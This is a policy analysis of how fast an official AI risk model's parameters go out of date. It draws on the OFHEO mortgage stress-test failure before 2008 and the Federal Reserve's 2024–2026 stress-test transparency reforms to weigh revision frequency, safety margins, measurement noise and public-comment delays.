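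If time horizons sped up in the same proportion, a four-month doubling time would become two months. The slow procedure would then end 512 times too low at e = 1 and 23 times too low at e = 0.5, while the fast one would end four times too low at e = 1 and two times too low at e = 0.5. This conversion is rough, and it applies one company's pace to the whole industry. Outsiders also can't check much of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

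*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI doing AI research. If so, better models will speed up the development of their successors, and D could keep shrinking while a slow revision is still under way.

### Where the formula fails

An error of 512 times is a sign that the formula is being used outside the range where it makes sense, because a probability can't exceed one. In the toy model, a system that scores 60% gives each attack an 8% chance of success, and multiplying that by 23 gives 181%. The prototype's ransomware attack starts from a 6.4% chance, so that estimate can be too low by at most about 16 times, however old it gets.

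One fix is to apply the growth to the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) instead of the probability. An 8% chance means odds of 0.087. Multiplying those odds by 23 gives about 2, or a 66% chance. The official value is then too low by a factor of about 8 rather than 23. For very small probabilities, multiplying the odds gives nearly the same result as multiplying the probability.

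METR's method for estimating time horizons has this form. It assumes that a model's odds of completing a task rise as a power of its time horizon divided by the task's length. The exponent plays the role of e, and anyone can calculate it from two published numbers, the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. The odds of success are 1 at the first length and 4 at the second, so the exponent is 1 if the first length is four times the second, and 0.5 if it is 16 times the second. A regulator could use this as a starting value for e on test tasks, but attacks on defended companies may not follow the same curve.

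The value of e is also unlikely to be constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between the time a task takes people and its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do.

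That objection is serious for anyone asking how fast AI is improving, but a regulator can partly avoid it because the formula uses only the ratio D/e, which is the doubling time of the risk parameter. If experts or uplift studies put attackers' chance of success at 2% one year and 4% the next, the doubling time is 12 months, whatever scale is used for capability. However, nobody has a series of such estimates for a catastrophic risk.

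There is some real-world evidence that e could be well below 1. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the formula, which compares the same parameter at two dates. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, and slower growth in practice means a smaller e. Research work inside two companies may be a poor guide to crime, however, because a criminal can fail many times and still profit from one success.

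Even small values of e can add up across parameters, because exponents add when factors multiply. If attempts per group and the chance of success both have an e of 0.5, total harm has an e of 1. The regulator's estimate of harm can therefore go out of date faster than any single parameter in it. Bottlenecks, such as a shortage of victims, make the estimate go out of date more slowly, because harm levels off while capability keeps growing.

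No value of e can describe a new pathway, because a growth rate can't describe a jump from zero. Suppose the toy model correctly puts ransomware losses at $20 million a year, and criminals start a different kind of attack that costs another $40 million a year. The official total is immediately only a third of the true total, even if every parameter is up to date. Updating the parameters more often wouldn't fix this error, because the regulator has to notice the new pathway and change the model's structure.

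### The cost of revising often

Since revisions take money and staff time, the shortest possible interval isn't the best one. Suppose each revision costs c, and the monthly loss from using an outdated model rises by h for every month of the evidence's age. A version's evidence is L months old when it takes effect and L + T months old when it ends, so its average age is L + T/2. The average cost per month is

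c/T + h(L + T/2).

A longer interval between revisions spreads the cost of each one over more months but raises the model's average age. The total cost is lowest at T = √(2c/h), the same square-root rule retailers use to decide how often to reorder stock. With invented figures of $2 million for a revision and $0.5 million for h, the best interval is √8, or about 2.8 months.

| Review interval (months) | Monthly cost with a 6-month lag | Monthly cost with a 1-month lag |
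|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.3 million | $2.8 million |
| 2.8 | $4.4 million | $1.9 million |
| 6 | $4.8 million | $2.3 million |
| 12 | $6.2 million | $3.7 million |

The lag L does not appear in the formula for the best review interval. In this example, cutting the lag from six months to one saves $2.5 million a month whatever the interval, more than the $1.8 million saved by moving from annual reviews to the best interval. A regulator that holds quarterly reviews but keeps the six-month lag gets less than half of the available benefit.

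The interval also does not need to be exact. Reviewing every two months or every four costs only about $0.1 million a month more than the optimum. Because the optimal interval scales with the square root of the cost of a revision, a fourfold error in estimating that cost changes the interval by only a factor of two.

Estimating h is harder, because an outdated number does damage only if a newer one would have changed a decision. Suppose the limit is $25 million a year and true harm doubles every four months. A system officially estimated at $20 million would cross the limit after about 1.3 months, while one starting at $5 million would take more than nine. The regulator could reasonably put most of its effort into parameters that affect systems near the limit and revise the rest less often.

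The straight-line loss is a simplification too. If the loss grows exponentially, like the error itself, each month of delay adds more loss than the one before. With D = 4, e = 1 and the loss starting at the same $0.5 million per month of age, the best interval between revisions falls to about 2.3 months for a one-month lag and 1.5 months for a six-month lag. A slow procedure is then a reason to revise more often, because each extra month adds to an error that is already large. Few regulators could manage six-week revisions, particularly if each needed a new panel of experts.

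Not every revision has to repeat every step, though. Murray and colleagues built their score mapping partly to simplify later rounds of estimation. If loading new test results into an existing mapping cost $0.2 million instead of $2 million, the best interval for that part would be about 0.9 months under the square-root rule. The regulator could then refresh scores monthly and run expert elicitation a few times a year, provided the old mapping still applied to the new results.

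### Building in a safety margin

A regulator that can't revise quickly can set its parameters higher than today's evidence supports, to allow for the growth it expects. To anticipate m months of growth, it multiplies each parameter by 2^(em/D). For the slow procedure, with D = 4 and e = 1, the choice of m has these effects:

| Growth anticipated | Error on the first day | Error on the last day |
|---|---|---|
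| None | 2.8 times too low | 23 times too low |
| 12 months | 2.8 times too high | 2.8 times too low |
| 18 months | 8 times too high | None |

If the forecast is right, a margin can cancel the whole effect of the lag, but it can't remove the drift during the version's life. With a 12-month interval, the official value stays fixed while the true value grows eightfold, so the margin only determines how the error is divided between early overstatement and late understatement. With a three-month interval, the true value grows by a factor of 1.7, and a margin aimed at the middle of the interval keeps the official value within a factor of 1.3 of the true one. A regulator with a long interval could instead publish a schedule that raises the parameter each month, but this would remove the drift only if growth kept to the schedule.

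Forecasts of capability growth have often been wrong. A regulator that used AISI's November 2025 doubling time of eight months to set an 18-month margin would have multiplied its parameters by 4.8. In February AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which implies a multiplier of 14, so the official values would have been about a third of what they should have been. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon for software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, more than double the previous best. Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

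The regulator could also set e too high. If it assumes e = 1 and the true value is 0.5, an 18-month margin is 4.8 times too high even on the last day. A toy system with a true harm of $20 million would then have an official estimate of about $95 million and fail a $25 million limit. Its developer could reasonably complain, and defenders might lose a tool for finding software flaws.

For catastrophic risks, adding some margin to the best estimate still seems justified. The regulator can lower an excessive value at the next revision, but nobody can recall open weights released under an outdated one. The regulator should publish the margin separately from its best estimate. Otherwise developers and outside experts can't tell whether a high number reflects evidence or caution, and the next modellers may add a second margin.

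### Revising in response to noise

Frequent revision is also dangerous because the regulator may change its model in response to measurement error. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, progress from the lower bound to the upper would take more than 14 months, while the time horizon would grow by a factor of only 1.7 between quarterly reviews. A regulator that reset its parameters each quarter from the newest model's time horizon would mostly be responding to measurement error.

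Changes to the test can have the same effect. When METR moved to version 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. That increase equals about two and a half months of real progress. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR (2026) warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

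Trends are more reliable than individual results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally cancels out when the regulator compares them with one another, but it still affects the scores if the score mapping depends on the absolute number of hours.

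The regulator can reduce noise by averaging several models' results or by ignoring small changes, but both add delay. The evidence in a six-month average is typically three months old. At e = 1, adding three months to the fast procedure raises its last-day error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3.4. If the regulator acts only when a parameter appears to have grown by at least half, it waits about 2.3 months for that much growth. Fitting a trend and using its latest value avoids most of this delay, but only while growth is steady. After AISI fitted a trend in February 2026, the next two models it reported on exceeded the trend.

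## What happened when a regulator never re-estimated its risk model?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a US mortgage regulator used a risk model that went out of date. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders or guarantee investors against losses on them. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. OFHEO set the capital each company needed to absorb losses with a stress test that simulated ten bad years. This was the only such attempt in the US before the crisis; the Federal Reserve's tests of large banks came later.

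Based on their reported figures, both companies passed the test in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually paid them $187.5 billion.

### What the model computed

Congress ordered the test in 1992, and OFHEO finished writing it nine years later. OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2001) describes the calculation. Every quarter, the companies submitted data on their loans, and OFHEO simulated ten years of heavy defaults and sharp interest rate movements. It calculated the smallest starting capital that would keep each company's capital above zero throughout. Suppose a company starts with $10 billion in capital and has $1 billion left in its worst month, in present value. It needed $9 billion to survive. OFHEO added 30% for management and operational failures, which raises the requirement to $11.7 billion,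 so this company would fail the test.

The law specified two interest rate paths, one rising and one falling, and the capital requirement was based on whichever path required more. The law also required OFHEO to base defaults on the worst regional losses it could find. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, 14.9% of which had defaulted within ten years. The simulation used the actual changes in house prices from 1984 to 1993 in the census region that contains most of those states.

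In any period a borrower can keep paying, default or repay early, usually by refinancing. Early repayment matters because a repaid loan can't default later, but it also stops earning fees. For 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, OFHEO gave each group of loans a default score, D, and a repayment score, R, by adding up points for the loans' characteristics. It converted them into probabilities as follows:

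chance of default = e^D / (1 + e^D + e^R)

chance of early repayment = e^R / (1 + e^D + e^R)

The default score depended on the loan's age, its original size relative to the home's value, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the home was worth. It also depended on whether the borrower was an investor and whether they had passed up a good opportunity to refinance. The repayment score used the same factors, plus the loan's relative size and measures of interest rates.

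The points are the model's parameters. A loan for more than 90% of the home's value added 0.233 to the default score, while a loan for 60% or less subtracted 1.150. Since e^(0.233 + 1.150) is about 4, the larger loan was roughly four times as likely to default, other things being equal. OFHEO estimated the points from a 10% sample of the two companies' loans, made between 1979 and 1997 and tracked until 1999. It published them in the regulation and never re-estimated them. The revision lag was therefore about two and a half years when the test took effect in the third quarter of 2002, and more than eight years when the companies failed.

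### What re-estimation would have changed

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed what an updated model would have shown. They couldn't get OFHEO's data, so they used a commercial database of loan records. When they fitted OFHEO's equations to loans from 1994 to 2000, they got parameters close to the official ones, which suggests that the database was a fair substitute.

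The researchers compared three versions of the model. They kept the published parameters in the first and re-estimated them every quarter in the second, using the latest seven years of data. In the third, they also added credit scores, whether the lender had documented the borrower's finances, local unemployment, and house prices by county instead of by region. They ran every version with the house prices and interest rates that actually followed, to separate errors in the equations from errors in the economic scenario.

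Even with that advantage, the published version forecast that only about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Between 2002 and 2006 the model's forecasts had been consistently too low, but only slightly, so a regulator that checked them against outcomes would have had little reason for alarm.

Re-estimating the model every quarter cut the errors after 2006 by about half, although the forecasts still rose later than defaults did. By the end of 2008, under the updated estimates, a loan for over 90% of the home's value was 16 times as likely to default as one for under 60%, up from four times. That ratio doubled twice in about eight years, which is slow compared with the four-month doubling time for AI capability used above.

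The extra variables improved the forecasts further. With them, the model predicted the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007, but predicted too many defaults from 2008 to 2010. Most of the improvement came from unemployment and county house prices. Credit scores and documentation, the obvious signs of looser lending, made no significant difference.

Frame and colleagues then ran the ten-year stress test. The table shows when projected losses first exceeded 0.45% of the loans' value, the minimum capital the law required for guarantees. It covers only credit risk on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business.

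| Version of the model | With OFHEO's house price scenario | With the actual fall in prices |
|---|---|---|
| Published parameters | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

Either re-estimating the model or using a harsher house price scenario would alone have brought the warning forward by three quarters. Under OFHEO's scenario, adding variables affected the size of the projected losses more than the date of the warning. When the government took over, the published version projected losses of 0.51%, the re-estimated version 1.7%, and the version with extra variables 3.7%.

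### Which errors came from slow revision

The outdated parameters were plainly a failure to revise the model quickly enough, because the data existed and the equations could have stayed the same. The missing variables were partly the same failure. Credit scores, for instance, became common in mortgage models only in the mid-1990s, and the database the researchers used rarely recorded them before 2002. A regulator could reasonably have left them out at first and added them later.

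The error in the house price scenario was of a different kind. OFHEO assumed prices would fall 11% from peak to trough, but they fell almost 18%, the largest drop since national price indices began. The right-hand column of the table relies on hindsight, since no revision schedule would have given OFHEO the correct path in 2006, and a stress test doesn't have to cover every possible disaster. However, Frame and colleagues do fault OFHEO for letting prices rise by 2% over the first ten quarters of the simulation, when new loans are entering their riskiest years. That mistake was there from the first day, and updating the data would not have corrected it.

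The test also counted only the companies' existing loans, not future lending. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so even the improved versions imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers find implausible. The 1992 law initially excluded new business and let OFHEO add it four years after the rule. In GAO (2002), Congress's audit office advised against adding it because the assumptions would be speculative.

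Re-estimating the model would not necessarily have saved the companies. A warning in late 2007 would have forced them to raise a lot of capital or cut back their business while house prices were falling, and less mortgage credit could have made the crisis worse.

### Why OFHEO did not update

The law made every revision difficult. It required notice and comment, and a published test specific enough for an outsider to apply. OFHEO therefore put every equation and parameter into the regulation, so changing any of them required a new rule. Lockhart (2010), a former OFHEO director, called the capital requirements "inflexibly written into the 1992 law" and described the model as outdated.

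That explains only part of the failure, because the law fixed the interest rate paths but not the points in the default equation. In the 2001 rule, OFHEO acknowledged that it had considerable discretion and said it expected "reestimation of the models" from time to time. Some commenters had asked for a routine update process, while Fannie Mae wanted changes severely limited. OFHEO committed to neither and promised only to follow ordinary rulemaking procedure.

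OFHEO also amended the rule at least five times. Its *Risk-Based Capital Regulation Amendment* (2006) took less than six months from proposal to final rule. The amendment added interest rate indices and updated definitions, but by design left the amount of required capital unchanged. A group of mortgage insurers asked OFHEO to count all the loans on a property instead of only one, and OFHEO ruled the request out of scope.

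A larger correction took less than seven months. According to OFHEO (2008), some equations had been recording profits on foreclosed mortgages when they should have recorded losses. The final rule in the Federal Register (2008) estimates that fixing this and a smaller error would have raised Fannie Mae's capital requirement at the end of 2006 from $26.9 billion to $36.6 billion, and Freddie Mac's from $15.3 billion to $20.7 billion. Both companies would still have met the higher requirements. OFHEO adopted the changes over Fannie Mae's objections, but they took effect in June 2008, less than three months before the takeover.

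So procedure can explain a delay of months, but not six years without re-estimation. Frame and colleagues attribute much of the rest to politics. OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget and was chronically short of money. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, a provision in its initial 2005 budget made the money conditional on replacing its director. OFHEO's staff had good reason to avoid changes that would hurt the companies. The companies also had an interest in keeping the rules rigid. Inman's *Freddie, Fannie say Congress trying have it both ways* (2007) reports that Freddie Mac's chief executive was worried about a bill that would give the regulator more flexibility over capital.

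This account is persuasive but circumstantial, since the researchers infer OFHEO's motives from its legal and political position. A simpler reason may also have been that nobody urgently needed to improve the model until it was too late. The fixed legal minimum was usually higher than the stress test's requirement, so for most of the period a better model would not have changed how much capital the companies had to hold.

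### What publishing the model did to the companies

OFHEO published the model partly so that the companies could plan. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", and the companies received the source code. Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise. The companies could calculate their requirement in advance, which gave them less reason to invest in their own risk management and let them take risks that the model measured badly. It also gave OFHEO less reason to keep developing the model, because every improvement would disrupt the companies' plans.

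Before the test began, commenters had warned that a company could buy cheap financial contracts that paid out only in the two official interest rate scenarios. OFHEO replied that a company could also hedge any scenarios added to the rule, and that it would run others privately. When both companies passed the first test in 2002, OFHEO noted with approval that they had been managing their activities to meet the rule since its proposal in 1999.

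But the study doesn't show that disclosure caused the losses. Investors' belief that the government would rescue the companies also weakened the incentive to manage risk, and lending standards for these loans loosened only modestly in the study's own data. The argument is most useful as a warning about combining full disclosure with slow revision, because a company has more time to exploit a known error if the regulator leaves it in place for years.

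### Would an AI regulator have the data?

OFHEO could have re-estimated its model without running any experiments. The two companies had more than 24 million loans between them, and new records of defaults came in every quarter. There is almost no comparable data on catastrophic AI harm.

The random error in an estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events. With 10,000 defaults it is about 1%, and with four events it is 50%. With no events, a regulator can only set an upper limit on the rate. If a catastrophe had a 45% chance each year, five years would pass without one about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, five years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out any annual risk below 45%. Ruling out an annual risk above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the AI systems would have to stay the same throughout.

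But the contrast is weaker than it looks from the number of loans. OFHEO had data on millions of borrowers but none from a modern nationwide crash, and millions of borrowers exposed to the same fall in prices provide only one observation of such a fall. It drew its worst case from four states in the 1980s. More data would have improved the default parameters, but OFHEO would still have had to judge how severe the scenario should be, and nearly all of a catastrophic AI risk model depends on that kind of judgement.

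An AI regulator could still use outcomes to estimate some parameters. Ransomware attacks, for example, are frequent enough that counting them could help correct estimates of how often ordinary criminals succeed. But even good outcome data arrive late. OFHEO assumed that 17 months would pass between a borrower's last payment and the end of foreclosure. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double four times in that period. A seven-year window like the study's would consist mostly of attacks made with AI systems that criminals had long since replaced.

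To re-estimate the risk of the rarest and worst harms, a regulator would have to run new capability tests and uplift studies and ask experts again for their estimates. These can show that AI systems have become more capable, but the regulator would have no record of past catastrophes to check the new estimate of harm against.

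## How much delay does public rulemaking add, and what does it buy?

An AI regulator with new test results and expert estimates still has to give them legal force. In the US, the usual route is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule becomes binding. OFHEO did this each time it amended its stress test. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) changed the models behind its bank stress tests for years without this process, but since late 2024 it has been opening them to comment. The Fed is therefore the best available case for studying how public comment affects an official risk model already in use.

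### From proposal to binding rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic steps. An agency drafts a rule and publishes it with its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may then comment, commonly for 30 to 60 days, though the act sets no minimum period. The agency has to answer the significant points. If it then wants a rule that nobody could have foreseen from the proposal, it has to propose again. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if its economic impact is large. Opponents can sue, and a judge can strike the rule down after finding the agency's reasoning inadequate.

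The comment period, the agency's response and the wait before a rule takes effect could take as little as three months, at about 30 days each. Agencies also have to gather evidence and estimate costs and benefits, and a White House office can take up to 90 days to review an important rule.

A 2009 Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of 16 rules found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. A 2012 GAO review of workplace safety standards found an average of more than seven years. Both counts start well before the proposal, while the agency is still doing its research, and both cover important rules rather than typical ones. OFHEO's amendments, which took six to seven months from proposal to final rule, are a better guide to how long a narrow change to an existing model would take.

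### Does procedure make rules ossify?

Some legal scholars think the worst delay never appears in such figures, because procedure discourages agencies from revising their rules at all. They call this ossification. Thomas McGarity gave the standard account in the *Duke Law Journal* in 1992. Courts had started to examine agencies' reasoning closely, while presidents and Congress had added more analyses for agencies to complete. An agency that fears losing in court collects more evidence than it needs and tries to answer every conceivable objection. After putting so much work into a rule, it is reluctant to reopen it when the facts change.

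Agencies may also switch to tools that need less procedure. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) describes how the US car safety regulator, after defeats in court, wrote fewer new standards and relied more on recalls, which deal with defects only after the cars are on the road.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the idea statistically in two articles, in 2010 and 2012. They found that agencies still produced many rules, often fairly quickly, and little evidence that extra procedure had seriously slowed them down. Richard Pierce replied in 2012 that ossification was real. He objected mainly that counting rules mixes trivial ones with the large, contested ones the theory is about. Counting also misses rules that agencies never propose, such as one to re-estimate OFHEO's default equation.

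Both sides are probably right, but about different rules. Procedure seems to do little harm to routine changes but much more to important ones that someone with money wants to stop. An official AI risk model would need both kinds of revision, so a regulator would want a procedure that handles them separately, like the one the Fed has tried to design.

### How the Fed used to change its models

Congress ordered annual stress tests of the largest banks after the 2008 crisis. The Fed feeds each bank's data and an imaginary recession, described by 28 economic variables, into 21 component models to project the bank's losses and income over nine quarters. The main result is the bank's capital ratio, which is roughly its shareholders' money divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

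Since 2020 the stress test result has helped set how much capital each bank must hold. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the simulated recession and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets over a year, its stress capital buffer is 3.5%. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would then have to hold $35 billion on top of the ordinary minimum. A change in one equation can therefore raise the capital a bank must hold by billions of dollars.

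The Fed revised the equations in its stress test models every year, sometimes during a test. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hotels were emptier than at any time in the data, and the model for commercial property loans produced implausible loss estimates. The Fed adjusted the model immediately. Without the change, some banks would have received capital requirements that did not match their risks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). From 2019 the Fed published the main variables in each model and some information about its structure, but not enough for a bank to calculate its own result, and it did not ask for comment before making changes.

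### The lawsuit and the proposal

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would start taking public comment on the models and on the recession scenarios. Trade groups representing the large banks sued the next day. They argued that a model that determines how much capital a bank must hold works as a binding rule, so the Fed has to make it the way agencies make other binding rules. The Fed had changed course before any judge could rule on this argument. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, was disappointed that the Fed acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

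The proposal followed on 24 October 2025, together with the equations and coefficients of the models. It set up a yearly calendar:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 October | Publish the next test's scenarios for at least 30 days of comment |
| 15 February | Publish the final scenarios |
| 15 May | Publish full documentation of the models, with all changes marked |
| 30 June | Publish the results |

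The Fed would also have to seek comment on any material change to a model, and answer the comments, before using the revised model in a test.

The Federal Reserve's proposal avoids OFHEO's mistake of writing every parameter into the regulation. The Fed asked whether it should put the models themselves into its rules, but it proposed making only the process binding. The equations stay in documents that the Fed can replace without amending a regulation.

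Taking comment on the scenarios makes the test's data older. The Fed does not want banks to learn the final scenarios and rearrange their assets to suit them before the balance sheet date, so it proposed moving that date from the end of December to the end of September. Results published in June would then rest on data nine months old rather than six. The banks wanted both the comment period and the fresher data, and SIFMA's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency*, from a securities industry association, lists keeping the December date among the industry's main requests.

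The Fed has partly solved this problem for the scenarios themselves. In October it publishes them with estimated starting values for variables such as unemployment, and in February it replaces the estimates with the actual figures. The public can comment on the method and the provisional numbers, so the final numbers don't have to be four months out of date.

### The frozen buffers and the final rules

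RegAlert's *Extension of Comment Period for Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) records that the Fed moved the deadline for comments on the models from 22 January to 21 February 2026. That was too late for the 2026 test, and the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it would run the test with the 2025 models, with a few exceptions.

On 4 February the Fed also decided that the results would not count towards capital requirements. Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports that the governors voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027. Bowman's reason was that waiting for comments would let the Fed correct deficiencies in the models first. The Fed still ran the test in June. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform.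 Their buffers did not change.

The Fed's governors adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 describes the final rules as largely the same as the proposals. The Fed will take comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. SIFMA (2026) and other trade groups had asked it to put every change out for comment, but the rules still require this only for material changes.

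Some details did change. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the final package averages each bank's results over two years, which the Fed had proposed separately in April 2025. The averaging will start in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks a year, and the worse result will count. Two provisions came directly from public comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026), published shortly before the vote.

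The Fed also published a new version of its model for projecting banks' income from sources other than interest, such as fees, and opened another 60-day comment period. The new version is meant to reflect the different ways banks earn money. This left that part of the test unsettled almost two years after the Fed first promised to consult.

Urgent changes are the hardest case. The proposal allowed the Fed to adjust a model during a test only if the change was not material. Material changes had to wait for public comment, however serious the model's errors were. The final rules follow the proposal closely, so they most likely keep this restriction. US law lets agencies skip public comment in some emergencies, but an agency that does so must be ready to defend the decision in court.

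### How long it took

The Fed's reform took 341 days from proposal to final vote. The comment period took up 120 of those days, including the 25 before the proposal appeared in the Federal Register. The Fed spent the other 221 days reading the comments, redrafting and deciding, so a shorter comment period would have saved less time than one might expect.

The Fed finalized the scenarios for the 2026 test much faster. It proposed them on the same day in October and published the final versions on 4 February, 103 days later. The Fed's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five comments, and the final scenarios were substantially similar to the proposed ones. The subject was narrower, the Fed had a fixed date to meet, and few people objected.

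The next table uses the earlier formula for outdated parameters to show how far a parameter would drift during each of these delays if AI capability doubles every four months. It leaves out the time for testing and the interval between reviews.

| Procedure | Length | Drift if e = 1 | Drift if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper minimum (30 days' comment, a month to answer, 30-day wait) | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
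| The Fed's 2026 scenarios | 3.4 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| The Fed's reform of the whole process | 11.2 months | 7 times | 2.6 times |

A fast comment round is tolerable even at that pace. At e = 1, it would take up most of the four months a regulator has if it wants to stay within a factor of two, but at e = 0.5 it would leave time for testing and a short review interval. After a year-long round, a new parameter would be badly wrong on the day it took effect unless the regulator had built in a margin for growth.

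Changes to what firms must report can also be slow. The Federal Reserve proposed revising the forms on which banks submit their stress test data, starting with figures for September 2024. Banks objected to the timetable, and the Fed published its decision only in May 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). An AI regulator that wanted developers to report scores at a new token budget could face a similar delay before it had the data for its model.

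### Barr's case against

Michael Barr, a Fed governor who ran bank supervision there until early 2025, cast the only vote against the final rules. He made his fullest argument when the rules were proposed, predicting in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that the test would become "an ossified exercise" that gives false comfort.

Barr argued that banks keep inventing products that carry new risks, so the models need quick adjustments to stay accurate. If every important adjustment had to go through a long public review, the models would fall behind. He also thought the schedule was unrealistic with the Fed's existing staff, because the same people would have to publish the models and scenarios, answer the comments and run the test every year.

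Barr also expected the comments to push in one direction, because a bank will object to an equation that overstates its losses and keep quiet about one that understates them. If the Fed accepts some of the objections each year, requirements can only fall, which Barr called a one-way ratchet. Even if every objection were correct, the model would still become too lenient, because nobody had looked for the opposite errors.

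As evidence, Barr pointed to the changes the Fed proposed alongside the new process. The new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on the industry's own estimates, which gives banks a reason to be optimistic.

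The figure shows that the proposed models were more lenient, but it is weak evidence for the ratchet because the Fed chose those changes before it received any comments. They may just reflect the views of its new leadership, who could have made them under the old, closed process with less public argument. Barr, however, saw them as a sign that the ratchet had already started.

He also worried that banks would game the test. Once banks can see the equations, they can buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, or make their balance sheets look safer on the test date. If many banks find the same weakness, they will buy the same assets, and the test will have helped create a new risk to the whole system. Banks may also stop investing in their own risk models and copy the Fed's. Frame and colleagues made much the same argument about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

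Publication also can't be undone. Barr complained that the Fed released all the details at once without first asking whether it should. If the comments had shown that disclosure did more harm than good, the banks would still have had the equations, at least until the Fed changed its models substantially.

This last point applies more strongly to AI. Publishing a hacking test would soon contaminate it, and a published pathway to a biological attack might help an attacker. An AI regulator would probably have to invite comment on its equations and its method of choosing tests, while keeping the test questions and some scenarios secret. Outsiders would then find it harder to comment meaningfully, since they can't check a score mapping very well without knowing what the test contains.

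### The case for comment

Bowman and the banks first argue that secrecy is unfair, because a secret equation can raise a bank's capital requirement by billions of dollars, and the bank can't show that the equation is wrong if it has never seen it. Secrecy also meant that nobody outside the Fed could check whether a change followed evidence or policy. In the $115 billion dispute, Barr could quantify the effect of the new models, and outsiders could check his figure, because the Fed had to publish what it was doing.

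Public comment may also improve the models. The Federal Reserve expected academics, financial analysts and banks to suggest improvements. Banks know their own products, and academics, unlike banks, have no reason to object only to the equations that overstate losses. If enough people like these academics take part, the comments will be less one-sided than Barr fears. The five comments on the 2026 scenarios suggest that this may be difficult.

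There is some evidence that scrutiny has found real weaknesses. The Fed credits public comments for two provisions in its final rules, and its decision to redo part of the income model suggests that the October version was not good enough. But nobody has yet compared the models' accuracy before and after comment, and only a severe recession would fully test them.

The third argument is that banks decide years ahead how much to lend and to whom, and capital requirements that change unpredictably make them more cautious than the risks justify. 鲍 reports that the Fed expects its changes to cut the yearly volatility of these requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

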